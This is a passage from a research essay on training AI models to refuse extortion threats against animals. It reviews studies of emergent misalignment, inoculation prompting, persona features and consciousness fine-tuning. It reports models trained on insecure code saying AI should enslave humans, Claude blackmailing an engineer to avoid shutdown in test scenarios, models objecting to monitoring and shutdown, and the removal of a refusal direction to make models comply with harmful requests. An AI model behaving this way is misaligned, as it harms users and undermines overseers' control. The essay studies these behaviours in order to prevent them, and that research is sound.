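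Training on a model's own answers doesn't always help this much. In a related test, it substantially reduced the problem for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. Written reasoning also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate under the exact instruction fell from 18.4% in the original version to 6.3% when the answers came from a model that had reasoned first, and to 3.1% when the training included that reasoning. A developer might therefore have the model write its own refusals and explain in each one that it is refusing because of the leverage and that the animals still matter. The reasoning could also cover acausal cases, where there is no message to train on.

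It can be hard to guess what will trigger a trained behaviour. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when given that instruction and almost never did without it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour at a substantial rate. Similarly, an honest vet who writes "this is not a threat" might trigger a rule about threats.

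Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. A forum post, *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment*, describes experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant reduced misaligned answers from 37.4% to 3.6%. On a smaller set of questions, restoring that sentence raised the rate to 36.8%. But the same sentence produced a rate of 39.7% in a model with no such training, so the increase is not evidence of a new weakness.

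The post found a clearer problem when the training instruction was an irrelevant fact, such as that Iceland has no mosquitoes. The trained model then gave misaligned answers about 17% to 25% of the time in response to other factual statements it had never seen in training. An untrained model gave none in response to the same statements. This matters because companies' instructions to their models are full of facts. The post tested only one small model, but anyone who reports a trigger should run the same comparison with an untrained model.

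*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports better results. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and some of the protection remained even with the instruction present. *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting* replaces the instruction with a removable component. Researchers train the component on the unwanted trait, attach it while the model learns the task, and then discard it. This produced fewer surprising triggers, though the size of its overall advantage is uncertain.

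#### The stratified version

*Don’t Inoculate Everything*, a 2026 paper by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, attributes the unwanted triggers to giving every training example the same instruction, which leaves the model with no examples of how to behave without it. In the paper's method, stratified inoculation prompting, examples that might contain the unwanted trait keep the instruction. Examples that are clearly free of it get various other prompts, some ordinary, some irrelevant and some telling the model not to show the trait.

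The method needs few clean examples. In the main experiments, the researchers repeated 250 of them, equal to 5% of the training set, to fill 1,250 of the 5,000 places. They tested this in five settings, each with a different pair of traits, such as answering in French and writing in capitals. On average, when prompts didn't ask for the unwanted trait, it appeared about as rarely as in models trained only on clean examples. The models also kept the wanted trait better than models trained with ordinary inoculation did.

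Giving all the clean examples the same neutral prompt reduced leakage a little. Using four kinds of prompt reduced it further, including under kinds of prompt left out of training. Repeating the clean examples also reduced leakage, but it did not reliably strengthen the wanted trait, which required more distinct examples.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested the effect of sorting examples incorrectly. Leaving the instruction off examples that contained the unwanted trait quickly made leakage worse, while adding it to clean examples did little harm. For threat training, this suggests that developers should leave the instruction off a dialogue only when they are confident that the model's answer shows no coldness towards the animals.

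The results may not fully carry over to a rule about threats, because the traits in these experiments were easy to separate. A program can count capital letters more easily than it can identify an extortionist's motives. The original instruction also still triggers the behaviour after training. The researchers could weaken this effect by pairing the instruction with some clean answers, or tie the behaviour to a password that the developer could block. Neither would be enough for threats, because extortionists supply the trigger and the model still has to respond by refusing.

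### Would contrast cases narrow the rule?

In threat training, the most useful contrast cases would describe the same suffering with and without a threat. Each case can rule out a different simple rule that a model might otherwise learn:

| Contrast case | What the model should do | Wrong rule it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Hens are overheating and nobody demands anything | Help them | Ignore suffering animals |
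| A vet asks for money to mend fans that failed by accident | Consider paying | Refuse any request that mentions suffering |
| An extortionist is polite and apologetic | Refuse | Refuse only angry messages |
| A manager asks about the poultry shed just after a threat | Consider the birds | Stop caring once a threat appears |
| The model expects a crueller farm to take a contract | Count the hens in full | Ignore any harm that would follow a refusal |

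The evidence suggests that such cases would narrow the rule, though perhaps not in every respect. The fish recipes are the closest test, because the harmful and harmless examples had the same form and differed in one main feature. The harmless examples kept the model behaving well in ordinary settings, but not in maritime ones. Every fish recipe was poisonous, so the model had no examples of good behaviour in maritime settings to learn from.

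A developer would therefore also need examples of kindness when a threat is present, as in the fourth row of the table. The stratified experiments give some support for this. When the researchers paired more clean answers with the original instruction, the unwanted trait became much less common under that instruction, and leakage elsewhere stayed about the same. Similarly, dialogues in which the model refuses the extortionist and then helps the animals might weaken any link between threats and coldness without weakening the refusal. This would need testing, since the experiments used instructions rather than threats.

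The developer also has to keep accidental differences out of the pairs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length accounted for much of the apparent power of a few good examples to erase emergent misalignment almost at once. When the researchers made the lengths comparable, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. If every refusal in a threat dataset is two lines long and every helpful answer fills a page, a model may learn which messages get short answers and which get long ones without learning anything about leverage.

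If the dishonest supplier sends exactly the same message as an honest one, no training can teach the model to tell them apart from the text alone. But the model can ask for evidence, or offer help that is of little use to an extortionist, such as sending an engineer to the chicks instead of releasing the deposit. Training could encourage these responses in uncertain cases. This would reduce the harm from both kinds of error, because the chicks get help if the supplier is honest and he gains little if he is not.

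### The same tests for category exclusion

The condition for category exclusion is easier to learn, because the model only has to recognise a hen. The model might still fail to recognise that the victims are hens, or wrongly treat another being as part of the excluded class.

The 15% limit also applies to the first error. If the model concedes to 60% of threats when it doesn't realise that the victims are hens, extortionists profit once they can fool it more than about 15% of the time. An extortionist could describe the hens as "a thousand mothers locked in the dark", but the model can ask what species they are. The species is probably harder to hide than who switched off the heating.

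The second error could matter more, because the model has far more chances to make it. Suppose 200,000 of the million conversations concern a person's welfare. If the model wrongly excluded the person in 0.05% of these, it would make 100 mistakes, as many as the threat rule makes with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each mistake would probably also do more harm. Under the two-step rule, a model that wrongly suspects a threat still looks for other ways to help, but a being with a weight of zero gets no help. The model is unlikely to confuse a hen with a person in ordinary conversations, but a similar mistake is more plausible with simulated beings.

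Contrast cases for training a model to exclude hens from concern would be easy to write, because the developer can take a dialogue about hens and replace the hens with people. These cases might teach the model to be indifferent only to hens, but that indifference would still apply whenever hens came up, while training to ignore threats would apply only in the rare conversations that contain one.

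The fish recipes also resemble category exclusion more closely than the conditional policy, because the trigger was a topic rather than someone's motive. If the comparison holds, a model trained to be indifferent to hens might give worse farming advice even when no hens are involved.

A model that has already learned that hens matter may pose a further difficulty. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false answers with no harmful content. When the training answers were about mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more obviously wrong. When trained on single false facts, the model became more misaligned the more strongly it still represented the true fact internally.

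For 11 of the 12 false facts tested, the model became less misaligned when the training described a coherent world in which the fact was true than when it used instructions to assert the fact. Training a model to say that hens don't matter might therefore make it more misaligned than training it on documents about a society that has never given hens any moral weight. This is only an analogy, because the experiments dealt with facts and a model may not represent moral views in the same way. If the analogy holds, it favours the conditional policy, which doesn't require the model to deny that hens matter.

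## What the training suggests to the model about itself

A training dialogue shows a model what to do and also gives it evidence about what sort of character would do it. Suppose a developer writes two refusals for the extortionist with the shed. In the first, the model won't send the password, says it is worried about the animals, and asks the police to look for them. In the second, it also refuses, but adds that the animals are not its problem. Both answers protect the firm, but anyone who read them would imagine two different people and expect less help from the second after a road accident.

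If fine-tuning affects a model in a similar way, the two refusals could lead to different behaviour in conversations unrelated to threats or animals.

### Insecure code and the security class

The main evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 and described again in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived people, though they sometimes behaved well. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which lists both papers among its research, puts the rate of this misbehavior at up to 50% in some models.

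The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a wider set of 48. In Nadaf's version of the test, another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish is excluded.

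Betley and colleagues also ran a control that matters more here than the main result. They kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The code was almost the same, but someone who provides it for a class is being helpful, rather than malicious or careless like someone who hides security holes in a stranger's program. Tan and colleagues think the classroom request acts like an inoculation prompt because it gives a reason for the bad code in advance.

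The control has limits. As the previous section described, the bad behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the difference disappeared. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

Where the control does work, it favours the conditional policy. A kind person might well refuse to pay an extortionist, so the demand explains the model's refusal, just as the security class explains the faulty code. But when a manager asks how to lay out a poultry shed and the model says that the birds don't matter, the only explanation is the model's indifference, because nothing in the request calls for that answer.

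### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose fine-tuning works like inferring which of three characters wrote the training answers. One is caring and firm (probability 0.45 before training), one is caring but gives in to threats (0.50), and one is callous (0.05). By Bayes' rule, each character's probability after one answer is proportional to its earlier probability times the chance that such a character would give that answer.

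For a refusal that voices concern, suppose that the likelihoods are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. The products are 0.27, 0.05 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.3225. The callous character's share is 0.0025/0.3225, or about 1%. The other rows work in the same way:

| Training answer | Likelihood if caring and firm | Likelihood if caring and yielding | Likelihood if callous | Probability of callous afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
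| Refuses and voices concern | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Refuses coldly | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 16% |
| Dismisses a class's suffering | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 39% |
| Dismisses a class that most people dismiss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that training follows Bayes' rule. But the example illustrates how a developer who wants the conditional policy could damage the model's character by writing the refusals badly. Here, a cold refusal triples the probability of the callous character, although the caring and firm character is still the most likely author, at 71%.

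The probability of the character who yields to threats falls from 50% to 16% after a refusal that voices concern, so the model learns to be firm. It barely changes, to 49%, after the model dismisses a class of beings that most people dismiss, so a model that has learned only to disregard insects would presumably still give in when someone threatened a night watchman.

Fine-tuning uses hundreds or thousands of examples, so small differences in likelihood could add up. If every answer were independent evidence, five cold refusals would raise the probability of the callous character to 78%. Ten dismissals of a commonly dismissed class would raise it to 85%, because the callous character is slightly more likely to give each one. But real training answers aren't independent. After one dismissal of insects, a second from the same writer adds little evidence. The effect of ten dismissals should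 lie somewhere between the effect of one and the effect of ten independent ones, which is a very wide range.

The list of characters may also be too short. Many people are kind to their neighbours and indifferent to hens. If the model already represents such a character, a dismissal of hens will mostly raise that character's probability, and the callous character's probability will rise less than it does in the table.

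### Evidence of a character inside the model

Nadaf compares two explanations of why training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. On the inference account, bad answers are evidence about who is writing them. The model uses the same internal representation of the writer for every subject, so changing it affects all its answers. On the accumulation account, training makes many adjustments that help with the narrow task, some of which happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

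To test this, Nadaf looked for a representation of the writer before doing any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Only the description changed, so any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from it. In each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120, along which the activity differed most. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and they were mostly separate from the directions for formal and casual style.

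Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing its activity along these directions at every step:

| What Nadaf did | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No harmful training, with the persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

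This is good evidence for the inference account, because Nadaf fixed the directions before training any misaligned model. But there is a serious complication, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the method may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, rather than something specific to misalignment. A good character could also refuse to pay an extortionist, so a model might still learn that refusal with the directions removed, but nobody has tested this.

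The stated purpose of the code had a measurable effect from the first step of training. On 69% of test questions, the first step on insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version did. The difference was only about 7% of the push the two versions shared. Even ordinary friendly conversations pushed the model in that direction, and slightly more strongly. Nadaf can't explain this shared push, which is the part of the result that best fits the accumulation account.

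Preventing the misalignment worked better than trying to remove it later. When Nadaf removed the directions from a model that had finished its harmful training, only 36% of the misalignment went away, and three attempts to edit the model's parameters afterwards failed. If this holds for other models, a developer who trains with cold refusals can't count on fixing the model's character later.

Nadaf also found weak evidence that variety in the training data makes the problem worse. Bad data covering four subjects moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the separate effects of those subjects would predict, even though the total amount of data was the same. The extra effect was small and did not show up reliably in the answers the model wrote, but it fits the inference account. Someone who disregards hens when designing a shed might just be thinking about costs, but someone who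 also disregards them in cooking, travel and medical research probably doesn't care about hens. A developer who wants category exclusion to hold everywhere would have to include that kind of variety.

### Documents and answers

Others have found similar representations. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reported that a misaligned persona feature controls emergent misalignment. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that goes with some recognisable kind of content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features for manipulation, mockery and "uncensored" characters in four smaller open models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

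Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for the ones that activated these features most strongly. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. If the features came from writing like this, training a model on more of it might be enough to make the model misaligned.

The researchers had one model write a suitable prompt for each page and another clean up the page while keeping its content and tone. Training on these human-written texts produced misaligned answers at most 4.58% of the time, and in that run 32% of the answers were incoherent. They also had a model write a new question and answer inspired by each page. Training Gemma 3 27B on those pairs produced misaligned answers up to 10.42% of the time, with under 10% incoherent. With the same model and settings, pairs inspired by random web pages produced misaligned answers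 3.96% of the time, so the subject matter contributed.

Each text in both sets followed a prompt, so a prompt alone doesn't produce the effect. The texts in the second set read like an assistant's answers, and a language model had written them. Vetter and colleagues can't yet tell which of these two features produced the effect. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the role of assistant. A villainous answer in the assistant's place is evidence about the assistant in a way that a web page about a villain isn't.

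This is another reason to expect documents about a society that ignores hens to do less damage than dialogues in which the assistant dismisses them. But the documents might also do less to make the assistant ignore hens, since the developer is relying on the model to apply them to itself.

### Losing the ability to keep characters apart

Harmful training may also damage the model's ability to represent characters at all. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to answer 30 questions about morality while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models answered every question ten times as each character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

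GPT-4o gave an extreme answer, 0 or 5, 19% of the time before further training, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers also varied more when the same character answered the same question repeatedly. After training on insecure code, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with 2 after training on secure code and 0 before further training. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't fall detectably, so the model hadn't simply become less capable.

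Costa and Vicente found a modest version of the same change in a larger model, Qwen3-235B. In the final layer, the differences between 1,000 characters took up 10.5% fewer effective dimensions after training on insecure code. Training on secure code produced about a third of this drop. Averaged over all layers, the two kinds of training differed by only about half a percentage point.

This account competes with the idea of a shift to a darker character, but both could be true of the same model. If a model trained to exclude hens has shifted towards a callous character, its answers about other animals should become consistently colder. If its characters have collapsed, it might rate the suffering of pigs as extremely important in one conversation and irrelevant in the next, so a developer who asked only once could get either answer.

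Costa and Vicente also found that the original models gave care and fairness low ratings on questionnaires when playing toxic characters. Most models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when answering as themselves. A model could therefore express great concern for others on a questionnaire and still give malicious advice.

### Common and rare exclusions

Training a model to disregard insects should be weaker evidence of a callous character than training it to disregard dogs, because most people swat flies but few would say that a dog's pain doesn't matter. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but an experiment on taste tested something similar.

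In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to answer open questions about music, architecture and similar subjects with unpopular preferences. None of the answers were harmful or went against the user's instructions. The trained model still gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions that Betley and colleagues used. Training on popular preferences, expressed in the same settings and just as forcefully, caused notably less misalignment. The pattern held when Woodruff made the wording milder and added long explanations, and it appeared in a second model.

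This suggests that a harmless but unusual opinion can change a model, and that a common one changes it less. But Woodruff had reason to expect this result, because models that were already misaligned tended to express unpopular tastes, and the preferences in the training data came from a list based on what such models liked. Some of the effect may therefore come from the link between those tastes and misaligned models, not from unpopularity in general. One reader of the post also asked whether the trained model had become evil or had only learned to say unpopular things, since many evil opinions are unpopular too.

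If popularity does matter, it matters that many people kill insects without thinking about it, but far fewer say that an insect's suffering counts for nothing. A dialogue in which the model only recommends a fly trap is ordinary, and it would probably do little to the model's character. It would also do little to teach category exclusion, because a model that gave flies a small weight would recommend the trap too. To teach a weight of exactly zero, the developer needs dialogues in which the model disregards a vast number of insects for something trivial, or says outright that they don't count. Few people write things like that, and those who do may be joking or trying to shock.

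The effect of excluding hens is harder to predict because people's behavior toward hens doesn't match their stated opinions. People who eat chicken every week often object when they see how the birds live. There is hardly any settled opinion about simulated minds, so the effect of excluding them is also hard to guess.

The exclusions that are safest for the model's character probably also give the least protection against threats. People readily disregard insects because each one matters so little to them. For the same reason, a threat to a few thousand insects wouldn't sway most compassionate models, so excluding insects would help mainly against threats to enormous numbers of them.

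### Answers the model doesn't believe

Category exclusion could also make the model look dishonest. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that models trained on harmless but false answers became more misaligned the more strongly they disbelieved those answers. The answers covered mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Of the eight character traits the researchers measured inside the models, dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism increased the most in all four subjects.

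The trained models wrote the wrong answers to open questions, but they still gave the true answer a higher probability when they had to choose between it and a false one. A person who behaved like this would be lying, and the rise in dishonesty is consistent with that.

A developer might justify category exclusion with a factual claim, such as that hens can't feel pain. A model that has learned much biology probably represents this as false, so the training would closely resemble the experiments. The developer could avoid the false claim by having the model say that hens feel pain but that it doesn't matter, though this sounds more callous. For insects, the model could truthfully say that scientists are unsure whether they feel anything. But that uncertainty is a reason to give insects a small weight, not the zero weight that category exclusion requires.

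Ordinary checks on the training data would probably give the developer no warning. In the experiments that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran with single false facts, a standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples for any fact. That filter and a second one each caught 76% to 99% of the examples in sets of harmful medical and financial advice. Before training, the researchers also measured how strongly each set of examples activated the eight traits. These measurements showed that the facts were false, but could not distinguish the sets that caused more misalignment from those that caused less. Calm, polite dismissals of hens would presumably pass the same filters.

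The conditional policy can have this problem too. Suppose every refusal in the training data includes the claim that refusing is best for the animals in the shed. That claim is sometimes false, and the model may well represent it as false. It would be more accurate for the model to say that these animals may suffer because it refuses, and that giving in would encourage people to threaten others.

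### Whether stated reasons help

With the invented numbers above, a refusal is much safer for the model's character when it voices concern. The closest real test of whether reasons matter is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They measured how often it misbehaved in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaged research or framing someone for a crime.

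Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant had a similar opportunity to misbehave and didn't take it. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to value honesty and openness, which they removed before training. The assistant still did the right thing in these responses but discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

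This is roughly what one would expect on the inference account. Many kinds of characters might pass up a chance to blackmail someone, including an indifferent one or one that didn't notice the chance, so the action alone is weak evidence of good character. An explanation of why blackmail would be wrong rules out more of these characters. A bare refusal to an extortionist is also weak evidence, since a caring model and a callous one might both give it.

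A smaller set of conversations worked about as well, even though the assistant in them faced no dilemma of its own. Users asked for advice about ethically difficult situations, and the assistant gave careful answers. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. A developer could try something similar for threats by training the model to advise a farmer or a charity director facing an extortionist. The advice could explain why someone might refuse to pay and still care about the victims.

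Training on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Vetter and colleagues found that web pages had a weak effect, but these documents were about AI systems, often Claude itself, and language models had written them. Either difference could explain the stronger result.

There are reasons for caution. Anthropic was testing its own methods on its own models, mostly older ones, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why the methods work. The extra instruction probably changed the responses in other ways besides adding reasons. None of the scenarios involved animals or an outsider making threats. The training also didn't fully connect to the model's self-concept. Claude gave different answers about its values when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved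 more often in a test scenario when the AI had another name. A firm that renames the model might therefore get less of the character its developer trained.

Giving reasons does not always help. In Woodruff's experiment, long explanations of unpopular tastes did not remove the misalignment. A person who explains at length why she likes an ugly building still likes it, so the explanation does little to change a reader's idea of her. By the same reasoning, a refusal should help only if its explanation shows concern for the animals. A refusal that discussed only the value of the firm's password might be no better than a cold one.

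Giving reasons could also make category exclusion look less callous. A model might explain that insects probably have no experiences and that it has to set priorities. But others could then dispute those reasons. An extortionist could send the model new research on insect pain before threatening to harm insects, and the model might then give insects some weight. The developer could train the model to ignore such evidence, but that might make it look callous again.

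Voicing concern for the animals to the extortionist may work against the conditional policy, because he may think the model will eventually give in. The model can instead refuse him in one plain sentence and express its concern in its messages to the firm and the police. Those messages would be part of the training dialogue, so they should still count as evidence of a caring character.

### Explaining results after the fact

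Critics could object that persona accounts fit almost any result. When training on insecure code makes a model malicious, the explanation is that the model has taken on the character of a villain. If the effects had not spread beyond code, the explanation could have been that it took on the character of a careless programmer. After Woodruff's result, a reader proposed training a model on something even more trivial, and a reply reported that this worked too. One can always imagine an unpleasant character who would have written the training examples.

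Some results don't fit well. The educational version of the code should have been safer in Nadaf's own model, but it wasn't. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that emergent misalignment mostly doesn't appear in open models. Li and colleagues used questions' closeness to the training data, without referring to characters, to predict which ones would get harmful answers. According to Costa and Vicente, Li and colleagues also found a different pattern in models instructed to act as an evil character. That counts against a general switch to such a character.

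Defenders can point to models that describe the character themselves. Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, recounts that a model in OpenAI's replication wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". In another study by Evans's team, a model trained on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, began to identify as Hitler. The second case is more convincing because the facts were true of one particular person and the model named him. The first may only show that models are trained on the same kinds of stories that people read. A forum post, *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, argues that the success of inoculation prompting is also evidence that the model infers a role, rather than that its parameters are simply corrupted.

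The best reply to the objection is that Woodruff expected unpopular tastes to cause misalignment before training a model on them, and Nadaf chose the persona directions before doing any harmful training. Neither predicted the size of the effect.

The size of the effect is harder to predict, and the choice between the two policies depends on it. In the illustration, the callous character has a 0.6 chance of giving a cold refusal. If that chance were 0.3, the same as for the caring and firm character, the callous character's probability after one such refusal would be 9% instead of 16%, and further cold refusals would hardly raise it. A developer could estimate these chances before training by showing people the planned answers and asking which of several characters would likely give them. If the estimates failed to predict how the model changed, the developer would have good reason to doubt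 the persona account.

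## Whether excluding one class changes concern for others

A developer who trains a model to give hens no weight would want the model's concern for others to stay the same. In the earlier example, 10,000 of a model's million conversations involved animals and 200,000 concerned a person's welfare. If the stakes in each conversation are similar, a model that cared 5% less about people would do as much damage (0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000) as one that stopped caring about animals entirely.

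Nobody seems to have trained a model to exclude one class and then measured its concern for everyone else. The closest evidence comes from research on how models rate the minds of other beings and from attempts to make models more compassionate or less prejudiced.

### Models that deny having minds

Developers generally train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this training also affects how models rate the minds of other things. The study used Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all small models from 2024. On a scale from 0 to 10, each model answered 21 questions a hundred times, such as how far a cheetah experiences emotions or a car has free will. Five more questions were about the model itself, including whether it was conscious or had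 a soul.

The researchers then repeated the questions after altering the models' internal activity in one of two ways. The first alteration removed the refusal direction, a pattern of activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The models complied with 2% to 8% of harmful requests before this change and 77% to 100% after it. The second alteration added a consciousness direction, which distinguishes answers claiming consciousness from those denying it.

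| What the questions were about | Average human rating | Unaltered models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | – | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Cars, computers and other technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Mountains, trees, the wind and so on | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
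| Humans | – | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

The unaltered models rated technology much as 500 Americans did, but they rated animals more than two points lower. Removing the refusal direction significantly raised every rating except the one for humans. It also made the models express more belief in ghosts, telepathy and the like, but it didn't significantly change their accuracy at inferring what story characters were thinking.

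Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models attribute less mind to themselves and, as a side effect, to animals such as cows and fish, but not to people.

### What the ratings leave open

Attributing a mind to something is different from caring about it. A farmer may be sure that hens feel fear and still crowd them, and someone who doubts that shrimps feel anything may avoid hurting them in case they do. The questions were only about minds, and the models never had to give anything up for an animal. A model could therefore attribute more of a mind to animals after the refusal direction was removed and still give the same advice about crowding hens.

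Removing the refusal direction also isn't the same as undoing the training that discourages claims of consciousness, because the direction affects all refusals, including refusals to help with hacking. For one model, Kim and colleagues compared versions from before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The angle between the refusal direction and a direction for attributing minds widened from 100° to 110°, so the two became more opposed. There was no significant shift when the questions asked about physical or functional properties of the same things, such as a robot's durability. This supports their account, but the comparison covers everything the model learned at that stage, not just the training against claims of consciousness.

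The researchers chose the strength of the consciousness direction partly so that a model's ratings of its own consciousness would rise by 2 to 7 points, so only the changes in its other ratings are informative. These all ended up close to 7, so the altered models rated a car, a cow and a person almost the same. The rating for humans may have stayed the same only because it was already about 7.

The averages also combine very different results from the three models. Llama already rated animals at 6.23, almost exactly the human average, and removing the refusal direction raised this only to 6.63. The smaller Gemma model's rating rose from 3.02 to 5.99, and the larger one's rose from 2.92 to 4.12. The larger model's rating of its own consciousness barely moved, from 0.00 to 0.15, so in that model, at least, the higher rating for animals didn't depend on the model claiming to be conscious. Kim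 and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether a model's view of itself causes the other changes.

### When the excluded class includes the model

A developer might want to exclude AI systems because an extortionist could copy distressed chatbots as easily as simulated hens.

A model trained to believe that the suffering of AI systems doesn't matter learns something about itself from every training answer, whereas any change in its self-concept from learning to disregard hens is a side effect. The models that Kim and colleagues tested gave themselves and chatbots similar ratings, with no significant difference in any of the three conditions. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a model to learn a lesson about "chatbots" without applying it to itself.

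Training of this kind can also change preferences it did not target. The main evidence is *The Consciousness Cluster* (Chua et al., 2026), summarised in *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026). Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on claims to be conscious. The models then objected to people monitoring their reasoning, expressed sadness about being shut down, said they wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. The training text did not explicitly include any of these preferences. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

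Excluding AI systems might have the opposite effect, making a model less concerned about being shut down, which many developers would welcome. But training a model to claim consciousness and training it to deny that AI systems matter aren't exact opposites, because a model could accept that it might be conscious and still give itself no moral weight. Nobody seems to have tested whether the preferences that training didn't target would reverse.

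Ishikawa and colleagues' own experiment comes a little closer. They rewarded five small models for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness, and rewarded copies of the same models for doing the opposite. The models trained to express feelings gave in less to a user's mistaken opinions than the copies did, and did better on questions about social bias when the text contained the answer, but they did worse on a test of truthfulness. So how a model describes itself can affect its answers to questions about other things, although comparing two trained models doesn't show which changed more.

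A developer could try to avoid some of these problems by training the model to disregard only its own interests. A nurse who disregards her own comfort seems generous, but she would seem cruel if she disregarded the comfort of all nurses. A model that disregarded only itself might likewise remain generous, and threats to delete it would give it no reason to concede. It would still be vulnerable to threats against other AI systems, including copies of itself if it regarded them as separate beings.

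### Documents that widened concern

Researchers have also tried to widen a model's concern. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,700 synthetic documents about animal welfare. Both work at Compassion in Machine Learning, a small organisation that wants AI systems to care about animals.

Another language model wrote the documents from a template that varied the institution, subject and format. One was a memo to a planning commission crediting wildlife-friendly projects with fewer displaced foxes and better crop yields. The documents presented concern for welfare as something competent institutions have, and none told the reader to care about animals. Many claimed that ordinary training in helpfulness and honesty leads AI assistants to empathise with other kinds of beings.

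For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers, which is a form of instruction tuning. They tested both copies on 26 questions about situations involving animals, such as how to move a colony of foxes out of a city park. Another model marked each answer on up to 13 points, including whether it considered the animals' interests and suggested less harmful alternatives. To find out whether the effect would last, they then trained both copies on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals:

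| Later training on unrelated examples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it shrank quickly, and the final difference isn't statistically significant. The amount of training text may explain much of the early gap, because the first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens (words or parts of words) about compassion and the second from only 0.19 million. The second copy's score rose by ten points between the second and third tests, although none of the training in between was about animals, so the test seems to partly measure how well a model answers questions in general.

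A separate comparison gives better evidence of a lasting effect. Its control model was trained on documents about urban density, generated by the same process as the animal welfare documents. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the animal welfare model scored 55.7% on the animal test and the control scored 44.8%.

#### The effect on concern for people

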